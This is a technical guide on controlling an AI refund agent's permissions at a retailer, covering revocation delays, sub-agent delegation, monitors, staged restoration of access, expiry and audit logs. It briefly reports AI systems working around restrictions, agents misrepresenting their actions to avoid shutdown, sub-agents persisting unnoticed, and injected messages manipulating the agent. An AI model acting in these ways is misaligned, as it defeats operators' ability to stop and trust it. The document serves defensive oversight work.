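Suppose a rule blocking an agent's refunds takes 5 seconds to reach the gateway. If the gateway checks every call against the current policy, the agent is blocked after those 5 seconds. If the gateway caches each permission decision for 60 seconds, it may have cached an approval just before the rule arrived, so the agent could keep issuing refunds for about 65 seconds. If the payment service accepts a 15-minute credential without checking with the gateway, the agent can use that credential until it expires.

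| How the refund is checked | Longest delay | Further refunds at 10 a minute | Most they could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, against current policy | 5 seconds | About 1 | $500 |
| Against decisions cached for 60 seconds | About 65 seconds | About 11 | $5,500 |
| By a 15-minute credential alone | 15 minutes | 150 | $75,000 |

These times are assumptions. AWS states that AgentCore applies policy changes "within a few seconds" and warns customers not to expect them to be instant, but it gives no upper limit. The retailer can measure the delay in its test system by sending a refund request every second after cutting the agent's access and noting when the last one succeeds.

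The 15-minute figure is based on an agent that received its credential just before the cut and can't renew it. If the agent can renew it, the cut never takes effect. Revoking the credential may not help either, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires. The operator then has to suspend the agent's account at the payment service or block the network route to it.

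People usually take longer to respond than any of this. If the operator needs 20 minutes to notice and investigate the burst, the agent will have issued 200 refunds before anyone orders the cut.

### What the agent leaves running

If an agent has queued 40 refunds for a payment service to process overnight, they may still go out after the operator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its program end, because the service has already accepted them. Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse a case like this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* and explain how little each of these signs of success proves.

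| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The platform confirms the cancellation | The platform accepted the request | Work already under way or handed on |
| The agent's program has ended | That one program has ended | Remote tasks, timers and queued jobs |
| The payment service has revoked the token | That token no longer works | Other credentials derived from it, and refunds already accepted |

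The proposed remedy is a barrier at each service that can produce an effect, so that the service itself refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn permission. The operator also needs a record of what each service accepted before its barrier went up. If that record has gaps, the operator can't know whether the agent's actions have stopped, and waiting longer won't confirm that they have.

In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, cancelling an action that was already scheduled did not stop it from taking effect. Withdrawing the permission did not stop it either, unless there was a barrier at the receiving end, in which case the service refused the action. The tests involved no real payment or cloud provider, so they support the logic but provide little evidence of how often this happens.

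The agent's own account of its actions can't replace these checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

Some refunds will have an unknown outcome. If the agent sent a $450 refund seconds before the cut and never received a reply, the customer may or may not have the money. Zhou and Zhang point out that only the service's own record can settle whether the refund went through, even if a retry is blocked. Until someone checks that record, the retailer should treat the $450 as spent.

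Otherwise, a supervisor who takes over the case may pay it a second time. Payment services can often catch a duplicate if both attempts carry the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may change the details after a timeout, split the request or switch tools, so that the identifiers no longer match. A supervisor paying by hand would probably create a new identifier too.

Sub-agents are harder to find. Suppose the refund agent has divided its backlog among four sub-agents and given each a credential for the payment service. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after their supervising agent has stopped. They recommend that the supervising agent pass the shutdown on to its sub-agents, that every sub-agent have a limited lifespan, and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

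The supervising agent has to pass on the shutdown, but it may be the one that has gone wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) favors a form of revocation in which cancelling the original credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, whether or not any agent cooperates. For the retailer, this works only if the payment service can trace each credential to the one it was derived from.

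Cutting everything downstream can also stop legitimate work. If one of the four helpers also reads photos of damaged goods for the warranty team, disabling it would stop that team's work. *VERA* (2026) therefore withdraws only the delegation concerned, and an agent that still has another valid authorisation stays active. Zhu and Wang add that the helper may continue a job only after a fresh check under the other authorisation. Without that check, someone could relabel the suspect refunds as warranty work.

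### Restricting an agent automatically

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends "trigger-action protocols", which restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends monitoring that can raise an alert or pause the agent when a pattern looks unusual.

A simple limit would be enough for the Saturday burst. If it were set at 20 refunds in ten minutes, about five times the normal pace, the agent would reach it in two minutes. If an operator would otherwise take 20 minutes to stop the agent, the limit would prevent about 180 refunds, worth up to $90,000.

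A patient fraudster would stay below the limit. Catching one requires a monitor that tracks the agent's actions over many steps. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. That is enough warning for software to act, but rarely enough for a person.

Such monitors also raise false alarms. If one wrongly flags 1 request in 1,000, the retailer gets about 219 false alarms a year, perhaps for a single real attack. The cost depends on what each alarm sets off:

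- If the agent needs approval for every refund for an hour, each alarm takes 50 minutes of a supervisor's time. That comes to about 180 hours a year.
- If the agent stops for an hour and nobody covers for it, about 5,500 customers a year have to wait.

The first is worth accepting to prevent one loss of $90,000, but the second probably isn't. An automatic stop also lets troublemakers shut down the refund desk just by behaving suspiciously enough to trigger it. Software should therefore impose the mild cuts and call a person to decide on the strong ones. An agent that could do irreversible damage within seconds might justify an automatic stop.

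Frequent false alarms also teach people to dismiss real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often without weakening the protection. It doesn't publish a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how well the tuning has worked.

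Letting the user override the alarm is practical, but the user also wants the work finished. At the retailer, the operator should decide whether to override it, and should record what showed the alarm to be false. The operator can do this alone because lifting the restriction only restores a policy that two people have already signed. After a real incident, that policy is in doubt, so restoring access needs both signatures again.

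### Giving access back

Unlike an emergency grant, an emergency restriction shouldn't expire automatically. If the Saturday ban expired after four hours, the agent would resume the same refunds whether or not anyone had found the cause. The ban should stay until someone lifts it, and its review should have a deadline so that the managers don't forget about the ban.

A July 2026 post by OpenAI is a rare public account of a company withdrawing a model's access and restoring it. OpenAI was trying out the model, which could work alone for long periods, in limited, monitored internal use. It paused access after the model worked around some restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not covered.

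The company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added the monitor, which examines the whole session because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In the several weeks before the post appeared, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

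This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes no counts. The rerun was also a fairly easy test, since the same incidents had shaped the fixes, and OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a rerun. Restoring only limited access was therefore sensible.

The retailer can follow the same order. Its investigators find that fraudsters have been sharing a message that makes the agent treat a delivered parcel as returned. Version 8 also let the agent pay these claims, because its ordinary permission checks only the amount. The new version requires either a warehouse scan of the returned item or the carrier's confirmation that the parcel is lost, and sends other claims to a supervisor.

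The retailer adds several of Saturday's bad refunds to its fixed test cases. It also replays the whole day and an ordinary month to check that the new rule blocks the fraud without blocking most genuine claims. Simulated customers then try variations on the fraudsters' message, since the next group will word it differently.

Access returns in steps:

| Step | What the agent may do | What must happen before the next step |
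|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose refunds for supervisors to pay | 300 proposals without a bad one |
| 2 | Pay refunds under $100, at most 50 a day | Three days in which a person reads every refund and finds none wrong |
| 3 | Pay refunds under $500 | Two weeks without a new warning sign |
| 4 | Pay lost-parcel refunds under $800 | |

If 300 proposals contain no bad refunds, the rule used for the shadow trial gives 95 percent confidence that the rate of bad refunds is no higher than about 1 percent. That wouldn't be enough for full access, but the second step limits the possible loss to $5,000 a day. The agent should also start that step with new credentials, in case someone copied the old ones during the incident.

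## Setting expiry dates and renewing permissions

Version 8 of the refund policy ends on January 31, 2027, unless someone renews it. An end date keeps a forgotten permission from staying in force indefinitely, and anyone who still needs the permission after that date has to ask for it. But an end date on a prohibition can do harm, and one that arrives while an agent is halfway through a job can stop it from finishing.

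### What can expire, and after how long

| What ends | Typical life | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A stored "allow" decision | Seconds, up to a minute | The gateway reuses its last answer for an identical call |
| A one-off approval | One use, within minutes | A supervisor clears one odd-looking $450 refund |
| A credential | 15 minutes to an hour, or until the job ends | The agent's token for the payment service |
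| An emergency grant | Hours | Refunds of double charges after Thanksgiving |
| An exception | Days to a month | Refunds for a recalled $650 coffee machine without a supervisor |
| A standing permission | Three months to a year | Lost-parcel refunds under $800 |
| A whole policy version | Months to a year | Version 8 |

An exception is a departure from the policy for one named case, such as the coffee machine's recall.

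These lengths are sensible starting points, not research findings. They depend on how fast the facts behind a decision can change and how much effort it takes to decide again. A program can fetch a new token every 15 minutes with almost no overhead, which is harmless as long as the gateway still checks every call against the policy. Renewing a permission takes a person's attention, so doing it every 15 minutes would be impractical.

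*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that do little damage and are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it proposes permissions that adapt to the risk.

On AgentCore, every end date depends on a scheduled job, so a second job should run each morning and list any rule still in force after its end date.

### Why forgetting should remove access

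Suppose the retailer approves ten exceptions a month. Without end dates, it has 120 of them after a year, including several for recalls that finished long ago. If each exception lasts one month and the managers renew 20 percent of them each time, the number in force (*N*) settles at 12.5:

```
N = 10 new exceptions + 20% of last month's N
N = 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 / 0.8 = 12.5
```

It reaches that level quickly, with 10 in the first month, 12 in the second and 12.4 in the third. The result depends heavily on how often the managers say yes.

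| Share renewed each month | In force after a year | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 47 | 50 |
| 95% | 92 | 200 |
| 100% | 120 | Keeps growing |

If the retailer renews every exception, it has the same exceptions as before, plus the work of renewing them. Longer limits also raise the total. With a three-month limit and the same 20 percent renewed, the total settles at 37.5.

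Approvals can accumulate quickly in ordinary use of coding agents. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents store their users' approvals. Four turn an approval into a reusable rule that allows later actions. The researchers gave these four agents a series of harmless tasks to build up approvals. They then measured how many new actions would run without asking, when the same actions would have needed permission at the start.

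In Goose, which saves an approval for a whole tool, the share reached 100 percent after a single task. Gemini CLI saves the name of the command, and its share rose from 12 percent after one task to 84 percent after 64. Codex and OpenCode match more of the command, and their shares reached only 12 and 11 percent after 64 tasks. Leftover approvals also made attacks through hidden instructions more successful, but this effect disappeared when each approval ended with its task.

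Users then had to approve the same action again in the next task, which is a drawback because people quickly tire of prompts. Narrow approvals are a reasonable compromise for work that repeats every day.

Little research on agents covers how to end permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-lived agents, found that only 72 dealt with an agent's authority. Those works offered many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to let them expire.

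### How much granted access goes unused

The large measurements of unused access come from cloud accounts that belong to people and ordinary software. They say nothing directly about AI agents.

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) | More than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held |
| Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* | Identities used 1% of the permissions they held |
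| Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) | Identities used 2% of 51,000 permissions in 2023; half of the 51,000 were high-risk |

Microsoft sells software that finds and removes unused permissions, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. The 2024 report covers 209 million identities but only 51,000 permissions, so the 51,000 are presumably kinds of permission rather than individual grants. If so, the report's 2 percent figure doesn't measure how much access a typical account leaves unused. The 2021 figure, which draws on assessments at more than 150 organisations, comes closer to measuring that.

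Even so, the pattern is probably real. Cloud roles often bundle many permissions, and an administrator who needs three of them grants the whole role. An agent with a general cloud role could therefore have as many unneeded permissions as a person, while a refund agent with five tools can have far fewer.

The evidence on agents themselves is anecdotal. The security publication SC Media describes marketing agents that can still write to a database months after their campaign ended, but doesn't report how many there are.

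Google's Android system offers a precedent for removing unused access automatically. Since version 11, released in 2020, it has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that nobody has opened for a few months, unless the user exempts them. The loss rarely matters, because the app can ask again the next time the user opens it. An agent, however, may need a lost permission to serve a customer at night, when nobody is there to restore it, so the retailer should warn someone before removing it.

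### Why a prohibition shouldn't simply lapse

When a permission expires, default deny takes over and the agent loses access. When a prohibition expires, any permission underneath it starts to work again. Suppose the head of refunds had written the gift-card ban as a temporary measure:

```
// Temporary ban, with a dangerous end date
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
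) when {
  context.now < datetime("2027-01-15T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.destination == "gift_card"
};
```

On January 15, the ban stops applying. The ordinary permission for refunds under $500 then allows a $300 refund to a gift card, without an error or an alert. The people who benefit won't complain, as with any wrongly loosened rule.

The argument for letting temporary bans lapse is mainly about bans that software creates. The industry group NHI Mgmt Group warns in *What breaks when auto-generated policies are shipped without rollback controls?* that such a rule can outlast the signal that prompted it and lock out the administrators who are trying to fix the incident. It recommends tying each temporary rule to an incident, an owner and an end time. It would let a rule lapse automatically if the trigger was weak, such as a low-confidence anomaly score. It says that some organisations need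 a person to approve restoring access after a verified compromise, but acknowledges that no universal standard exists.

A principle from Goujon requires explicit authorisation for every act that an agent carries out on its own. This suggests an argument for the other side, because a ban that lapses by itself restores the agent's access without anyone deciding to. Neither source has measurements, but the two views are compatible. If the retailer's monitoring software requires approval for every refund because of one odd hour, that restriction can lapse after an hour without further warning signs. The gift-card ban followed an actual fraud, so it should stay until someone lifts it.

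The retailer can give such a ban a review date instead of an end date. On January 15, the head of refunds gets a reminder to decide whether the ban is still needed, and another every morning until someone responds. Meanwhile, the ban stays in force. Forgetting to review it would lead to some complaints and a stream of annoying reminders, but that is better than risking more fraud because the ban lapsed unnoticed.

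### What takes over when an exception ends

When the coffee-machine exception ends, the agent should be working under version 8. An exception must always be followed by a named baseline policy, because without one the gateway could refuse all 600 requests a day or stop checking them, depending on the system. Version 8 also needs a named fallback, and its draft specifies one that keeps the gift-card ban.

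The baseline should be whatever approved policy is in force when the exception ends. Restoring a copy of the policy saved at the start fails when two exceptions overlap. Suppose a platform's rules have no dates of their own. The coffee-machine exception runs from November 1 to 30, and another, for a late shipment of winter coats, runs from November 15 to December 15.

| Date | What the software does | Result |
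|---|---|---|
| November 1 | Saves the policy and adds the coffee-machine exception | Correct |
| November 15 | Saves the policy and adds the coat exception | Correct |
| November 30 | Restores the copy from November 1 | The coat exception ends two weeks early |
| December 15 | Restores the copy from November 15 | The coffee-machine exception comes back, and nothing will remove it |

If the retailer had also moved from version 7 to version 8 in late November, restoring the copy would have brought back version 7 too. Adding each exception as a separate rule, and deleting only that rule when the exception ends, avoids this problem.

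### Ending access when the job ends

An expiry date is often a poor guess at when an agent will stop needing a permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that ends a permission when the subtask that required it is complete. In one example, an agent has to pass a new setting from one program file to another. It starts with access to the first file, requests access to the second when it gets there, and loses that access once the tests pass.

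Santos-Grueiro compared this with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the same tasks, so the agent lost nothing useful in these tests by giving up access. When the agent later tried to reuse ten expired permissions, the first system refused all ten and the comparison system allowed them all. The test was small and controlled, and the mechanism depends on someone correctly specifying when each subtask ends.

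Renewing a permission that has ended requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of work. The agent can't renew it just by giving a reason.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that, for high-impact or privileged actions, agents use just-in-time credentials, which a service issues when the agent needs them. They also advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

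For the missing $420 jacket, the gateway would check the refund against version 8 before obtaining a token that can pay $420 on that order, once, within 60 seconds. Someone who stole the token could at most trigger a refund the retailer had already approved. If each of the day's 600 payments takes two seconds, the agent needs a standing key for only 20 minutes a day, but the key is open to misuse for the other 23 hours and 40 minutes. The drawback of single-use tokens is that no refund can go out while the service that issues them is down.

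An approval can also stop being justified before its time limit is up. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examined 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. Five of the flaws left an approval usable after a fact it depended on had changed. At the retailer, a supervisor might approve a refund at 2:00 because the carrier reports the parcel lost. If the carrier finds the parcel at 2:05, the approval should end then, even if it was set to last until 2:30.

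A change to the agent can have the same effect. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old permission still holds once the agent's model, memory or task has changed. In its scheme, the agent's current authority can vary up to a fixed limit, which nothing the agent does while running can raise.

If every small change ended every permission, people would soon approve renewals without reading them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates changes that matter to a permission from those that don't. In its simulation of share trading, a relevant change invalidated the old authorisation, and the gateway rejected an order before it reached the broker. An irrelevant change had no effect. For the refund agent, a new model should trigger an early renewal, but a spelling correction in its greeting shouldn't.

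### When an agent passes a permission on

An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent usually has to give it some access too. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is the record of who passed which permission to whom. Without it, an operator who finds a sub-agent issuing refunds can't tell whose authority it is using or when that authority should have ended.

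*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what such a permission should specify: the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on value, the expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. A holder who passes the permission on may narrow it but never widen it.

A delegated permission must not outlast the permission it came from. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states this as a rule that the delegated permission's lifetime can't exceed the original's. Checking this requires comparing expiry times, not just durations. Suppose the refund agent receives a 60-minute permission at 2:00 and passes it to a sub-agent at 2:50, also for 60 minutes. The durations are equal, but the sub-agent's permission ends at 3:50, 50 minutes after the original expires.

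The architecture checks the whole chain on every call, so the sub-agent loses its access when the original permission ends. A payment service that receives only the sub-agent's token can't check the chain, so the retailer should calculate the sub-agent's end time from that of the original permission, which leaves the sub-agent ten minutes in this example.

The architecture also requires every delegation to have an end date. A sub-agent that runs for weeks gets a series of short permissions, and the system logs each renewal. This makes long-running access visible, but if a program renews the permission every hour without anyone's approval, short permissions give no more protection than one long permission would.

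End times don't limit how much the sub-agents do before then, so two of them could each pay the last refund allowed on an order. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving that refund for one sub-agent before it acts, much like the places under the emergency grant. Their list of open research problems includes time-limited human approvals and revocation across chains of agents that form during the work.

### Deciding whether to renew

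In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, permissions that an administrator grants directly to an agent persist indefinitely and bypass approval, according to *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*. The alternative is an access package, a bundle of permissions with its own rules for approval and expiry.

As the end date approaches, the service notifies the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. The sponsor can request an extension if the rules allow one, which can trigger another approval. Microsoft's overview of agent governance explains that if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is the right default, but it relies on the agent having a sponsor who still works at the organization, so the retailer's draft also names a deputy.

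An access review is a periodic check of whether each permission is still needed, and it should supply the evidence for renewal. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining automated analysis with human review. Software can scan every agent's permissions daily and find unused ones. Reviewers can add information missing from the logs, such as whether an unused permission is needed for work planned next month. AWS warns that automated findings tend to lead to no action without human review, and that manual reviews alone happen too rarely.

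AWS ties the frequency of reviews to risk. An agent that can change production data needs frequent reviews, and one that only looks up information needs fewer. AWS advises against reviewing permissions only once a year or only after an incident, and against giving all agents the same schedule. It doesn't set a number of days for the formal review.

SC Media is more specific. It suggests monthly reviews for agents that access data, quarterly reviews for agents that automate tasks, and two reviews a year for assistants that talk to users. The refund agent does all three, so it should follow the strictest schedule. A monthly check of the usage figures and a full review each quarter would be reasonable for an agent that pays out money.

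For one quarter of about 54,000 requests, the reviewer might see this:

| Permission | Uses | What else the reviewer learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $500 | 41,000 | The fraud checks found nothing new | Renew |
| Lost-parcel refunds from $500 to $799 | 675 | The carrier confirmed every loss | Renew |
| Read a customer's whole purchase history | 54,000 | Each request needed only one order | Replace with access to one order |
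| Reissue a refund that a bank has rejected | 3 | No other tool can do it | Renew |
| Change a delivery address | 0 | Left over from a trial in spring | Remove |

The most heavily used permission is the one that most needs narrowing, a problem that also affects policies learned from logs. The retailer therefore shouldn't renew permissions automatically whenever the log shows recent use. If it did, an agent could keep any permission by using it occasionally.

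Each renewal also needs a new reason that the next reviewer can check, such as "These customers would otherwise wait for a supervisor, and the carrier confirmed all 675 losses." "Still required" is too vague because it could apply to any permission. A permission should end if the only reason to renew it is that it existed last quarter.

### Reviewers who approve everything

A review achieves nothing if the reviewer renews every permission without checking it. SC Media says managers often have to certify agent permissions that they didn't request and don't understand, though this is editorial opinion rather than a study of reviewers. Anthropic's coding tests and Yan's experiment measured careless approval of single actions, so their results may not apply to a quarterly review, which gives people much more time. But a list of 200 permissions in technical language also encourages careless approval.

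SC Media recommends describing what an agent does for the business instead of which systems it can reach. For example, a manager could judge an entry such as "paid 675 lost-parcel claims without a supervisor, $640 on average". SC Media also recommends that the business unit share responsibility with the security team, because only the business unit knows when a campaign or project has ended.

The retailer can also check the reviewers. If a manager renewed all 200 permissions they reviewed over the past year, either every one was still needed or the manager wasn't looking closely. If each permission independently has a 2 percent chance of becoming unnecessary between reviews, the chance that all 200 were still needed is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent.

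### When an end date gets in the way

Expiry can interrupt an agent mid-task. If a refund conversation takes three minutes and the agent's token changes every 15 minutes on a fixed schedule, the token will change during a fifth of conversations, or 120 out of 600 a day. Fetching a new token at the start of each conversation avoids the problem.

A permission that expires partway through a task can leave the task unfinished. An agent might cancel a replacement parcel at 11:59 p.m. and be unable to issue the refund at midnight. Before a task starts, the gateway can check that the permissions for all its steps will last long enough. It can also give a task already under way a short grace period to finish, limited to the same order and amount. A grace period suits a permission that ends on a scheduled date, when nobody suspects wrongdoing, but there should be none if an operator has withdrawn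 the permission because of fraud.

January 31, 2027 is a Sunday, when the people who could fix a mistake are probably at home. It would be better for version 8 to expire when they are at work, such as on a Tuesday at 10 a.m.

Another objection is that many permissions may expire at once. If the retailer sets everything to expire on December 31, its managers will have to review the whole list in the busiest weeks of the year. They will either renew it unread or miss the deadline, which will stop the agent. Spreading 60 quarterly renewals over the quarter means reviewing about five a week. Permissions that serve the same task should still expire on the same day, because an agent that can cancel a replacement but can't pay the refund is worse than one that can do neither.

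The retailer can also test the effect of an expiry in advance. A week before the lost-parcel permission ends, the retailer can load a ban on refunds of $500 or more in log-only mode and count the allowed refunds that the ban would have blocked. If the count is 50, somebody still depends on the permission, and its owner has a week to renew it or warn the supervisors.

Some permissions look unused because they are rarely needed. A permission that the agent needs in one request out of 20,000 can easily be missing from a month of logs, as the drafting example showed, and has about a 7 percent chance of being missing from a quarter's logs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs about 60,000 requests, or 100 days of logs. Seasonal permissions need an even longer review period, since one for holiday returns may be idle from February to November.

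The owner can mark rarely used permissions, note what they are for, and have the agent use each one in the test system before every renewal. If a rarely used permission is also dangerous, the retailer can remove it and let the agent request it case by case. About once a month, a customer whose bank rejected a refund would then have to wait for a supervisor's approval.

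## Keeping records and meeting outside requirements

In October, during the staged release of version 8, the agent refused a customer $650 for a parcel the carrier lost. The customer complained in March. By then nobody remembered the details, so the retailer could answer only from its records.

### What to record for each decision

| Field | Entry for the refused refund |
|---|---|
| Agent | The refund agent, with the release number of its model, instructions and tools |
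| Person acted for | The customer who made the claim |
| Request | `issue_refund`, $650, order number, original card |
| Facts used | Carrier status "lost", from the carrier's own record |
| Decision and rule | Refuse; no permission matched |
| Policy version | Version 7, with a fingerprint of every rule loaded |
| Exceptions in force | The emergency gift-card ban |
| Outcome | No money moved; the case went to a supervisor |

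Version 7 of the policy refuses this refund and version 8 allows it. Both versions were in use for refunds that week, each for its own share of orders, so the date doesn't show which one applied. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether the agent's gateway applied the right rule.

The version number alone isn't quite enough, because an administrator could edit a rule without changing the number, and the head of refunds added the gift-card ban to version 7 without renumbering it. In both cases, the retailer can use the fingerprint to identify the exact text, provided it also keeps a copy of the text for each fingerprint.

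The record should name the agent and the person separately. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that every agent have its own identity. If an agent is doing a task for one employee, each request should also carry that employee's identity, so that the logs show both. The refund agent works for the business, so it acts under its own identity. The record should include the customer's name, but the name gives the agent no authority.

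When an agent uses an employee's login, investigators can't tell whether the person or the agent took an unauthorised action, according to a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted by the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards. Thakker describes a similar problem when agents share one credential, because they all look alike in the logs.

All records of one piece of work should share a task number, including records of any part that other agents did. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and passes a task to a trading agent across an information barrier. Each agent stays within its permissions, so only someone who can see both agents' steps can find the breach.

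### What to record for each policy change

Version 8's draft already states its purpose and its owner. The change record also has to show what happened to the draft.

| Field | Entry for version 8 |
|---|---|
| Author | The policy engineer, by name |
| Approvers | The head of refunds and the risk manager, with the time of each signature |
| Text | A fingerprint of the exact text they signed |
| Tests | All nine sample requests passed; replay found 30 wrong permissions, and the retailer corrected the lookup; no unintended flips in 3,000 shadow calls |
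| Reason | Settle lost-parcel claims faster; stop the gift-card fraud |
| In force | The dates on which it reached 5, 50 and 100 percent of orders |
| End date | January 31, 2027 |
| How it ended | Replaced, expired or withdrawn, and by whom |

The record should include the failed test, because an engineer who sees only "passed" might later simplify the tracking lookup and bring back the split-parcel fault.

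Changes that don't alter the policy text, such as switching the engine to `LOG_ONLY`, need a change record too. AWS recommends alerting the security team as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions. If the team can't match an alert to a change record, either someone skipped the process or an intruder made the change.

Requests for more access need a record that a stranger can understand. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that these requests should make sense out of context, so that people can review and audit them later. For example, a reviewer could understand "Refund $1,400 to the card charged; the payment provider confirms a second charge" without reading the original conversation, but not "Customer upset, see chat."

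### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

The gateway should write the decision records, because it makes the decisions. It should send them to storage in a separate account, where it can add records but can't change or delete them. The agent should have no credentials for that account. People who can change the policy shouldn't be able to delete these records either, or one person could loosen a rule and erase the evidence.

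Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, treats an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. Parnes co-founded a security company and has an interest in the subject, but the point is sound. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. Tamper-proof storage would preserve whatever intent the agent stated, true or false. The retailer can keep the agent's explanation in a separate field, but it should take the amount, destination and outcome from the gateway and the payment service.

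To make later tampering visible, each record can carry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

```
fingerprint 2 = hash(record 2, fingerprint 1)
fingerprint 3 = hash(record 3, fingerprint 2)
```

If someone alters record 2, every fingerprint from there on stops matching. A person with full control of the log could recalculate them all, or delete the last 50 records. The retailer can make either change detectable by sending its auditor the newest fingerprint and the number of records every hour.

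The fingerprints can't reveal a refund that the gateway never recorded. To find one, the retailer has to compare the log with the payment service's list each day. If the service paid 540 refunds and the log contains 538 of them, two payments bypassed the gateway or their records are missing.

Logs can also leak secrets. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that keys and access tokens are often left unprotected in log files. The gateway should record a token's serial number rather than the token itself.

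Parnes argues for keeping logs a long time, because companies sometimes discover incidents late. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 600 records a day at 2 kilobytes each take up about 440 megabytes a year. Privacy is a better reason to limit how long logs are kept, because EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The retailer might keep decision records for two years and full conversations for six months, and suspend deletion during an investigation.

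### An auditor's test

An auditor can test all of this by tracing one refund. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want organisations to be able to reconstruct events this way and to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

The auditor picks a $1,400 refund from the payment service's list, because the gateway's log would omit any payment that bypassed it. The agent paid the refund at 23:42 UTC on November 27, 2026, during the double-charge incident. Version 8 allows only refunds under $800, so something else must have permitted it.

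Emergency grant 1 ended at 23:00, and grant 2 covered the same payment failure from 23:10 to 03:10. The decision record identifies the grant used as grant 2. Without the number, the auditor might find grant 1 and conclude that the agent had used it 42 minutes after it ended.

| Link | What the auditor should find | What a missing link reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | "Allow", under version 8 and grant 2 | The payment bypassed the gateway, or the log is incomplete |
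| Emergency grant | A numbered record with its scope and cap | Someone may have widened the agent's access outside the emergency route |
| Evidence | The provider's confirmation that this customer paid twice | The refund may be a fraud, even if everyone followed the procedure |
| Approver | The risk manager or deputy, who didn't request the grant | One person may have been able to widen access alone |
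| End time | 03:10, with a log entry for the rule's removal | The agent may still have the access, so someone should check today |
| Review | A signed review, dated December 1 at the latest | Nobody may have checked the other refunds under the grant |

A missing link doesn't prove misconduct. The deputy may have approved the grant by phone and forgotten to write it down, but the retailer then can't tell an honest shortcut from fraud.

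The auditor should also check the times. An approval entered after the first refund came too late to count, and a reviewer who signed one minute after opening the file can't have read 20 refunds.

Finding one complete trail is weak evidence that the others are complete. If a tenth of all trails were broken, an auditor who checked one at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding a broken one, and would need to check 29 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Grant 2 covers at most 20 refunds, so the auditor can check them all.

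### Five measures and how to game them

| Measure | Definition | How someone could game it | Countercheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exceptions with an end date | Exceptions in force that have an end date, divided by all exceptions in force | Enter December 31, 2099, or turn the exception into a permanent rule | Count only end dates within 90 days, and list new permanent rules |
| Median age of exceptions | The middle value of days since first approval, for all exceptions in force | Close an old exception and reopen it under a new number | Count from the first approval, and report the oldest too |
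| Share renewed | Exceptions renewed, divided by those that reached their end date that quarter | Let an exception lapse and approve a "new" one the next day | Treat the same scope within 30 days as a renewal |
| Emergency grants per month | Grants opened, whether or not the agent used them | Write one very broad grant, or use a shared administrator account | Report the money paid under grants, and check for large refunds without one |
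| Time from order to effective cut | From the operator's order to the last action that still took effect | Stop the clock when the platform confirms the order, or test an idle agent | Use the payment service's times, under load, and report the slowest case |

The median age doesn't show whether a few exceptions are very old. If seven of nine exceptions are under a month old and two date from 2024, the median is still under a month.

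A low number can also be a sign of a problem. If emergency grants fall to zero during the holidays, the season may be quiet, or staff may have found an easier way around the limit. Managers should use the measures to decide what to investigate. Paying bonuses for good figures would encourage every form of manipulation listed in the table.

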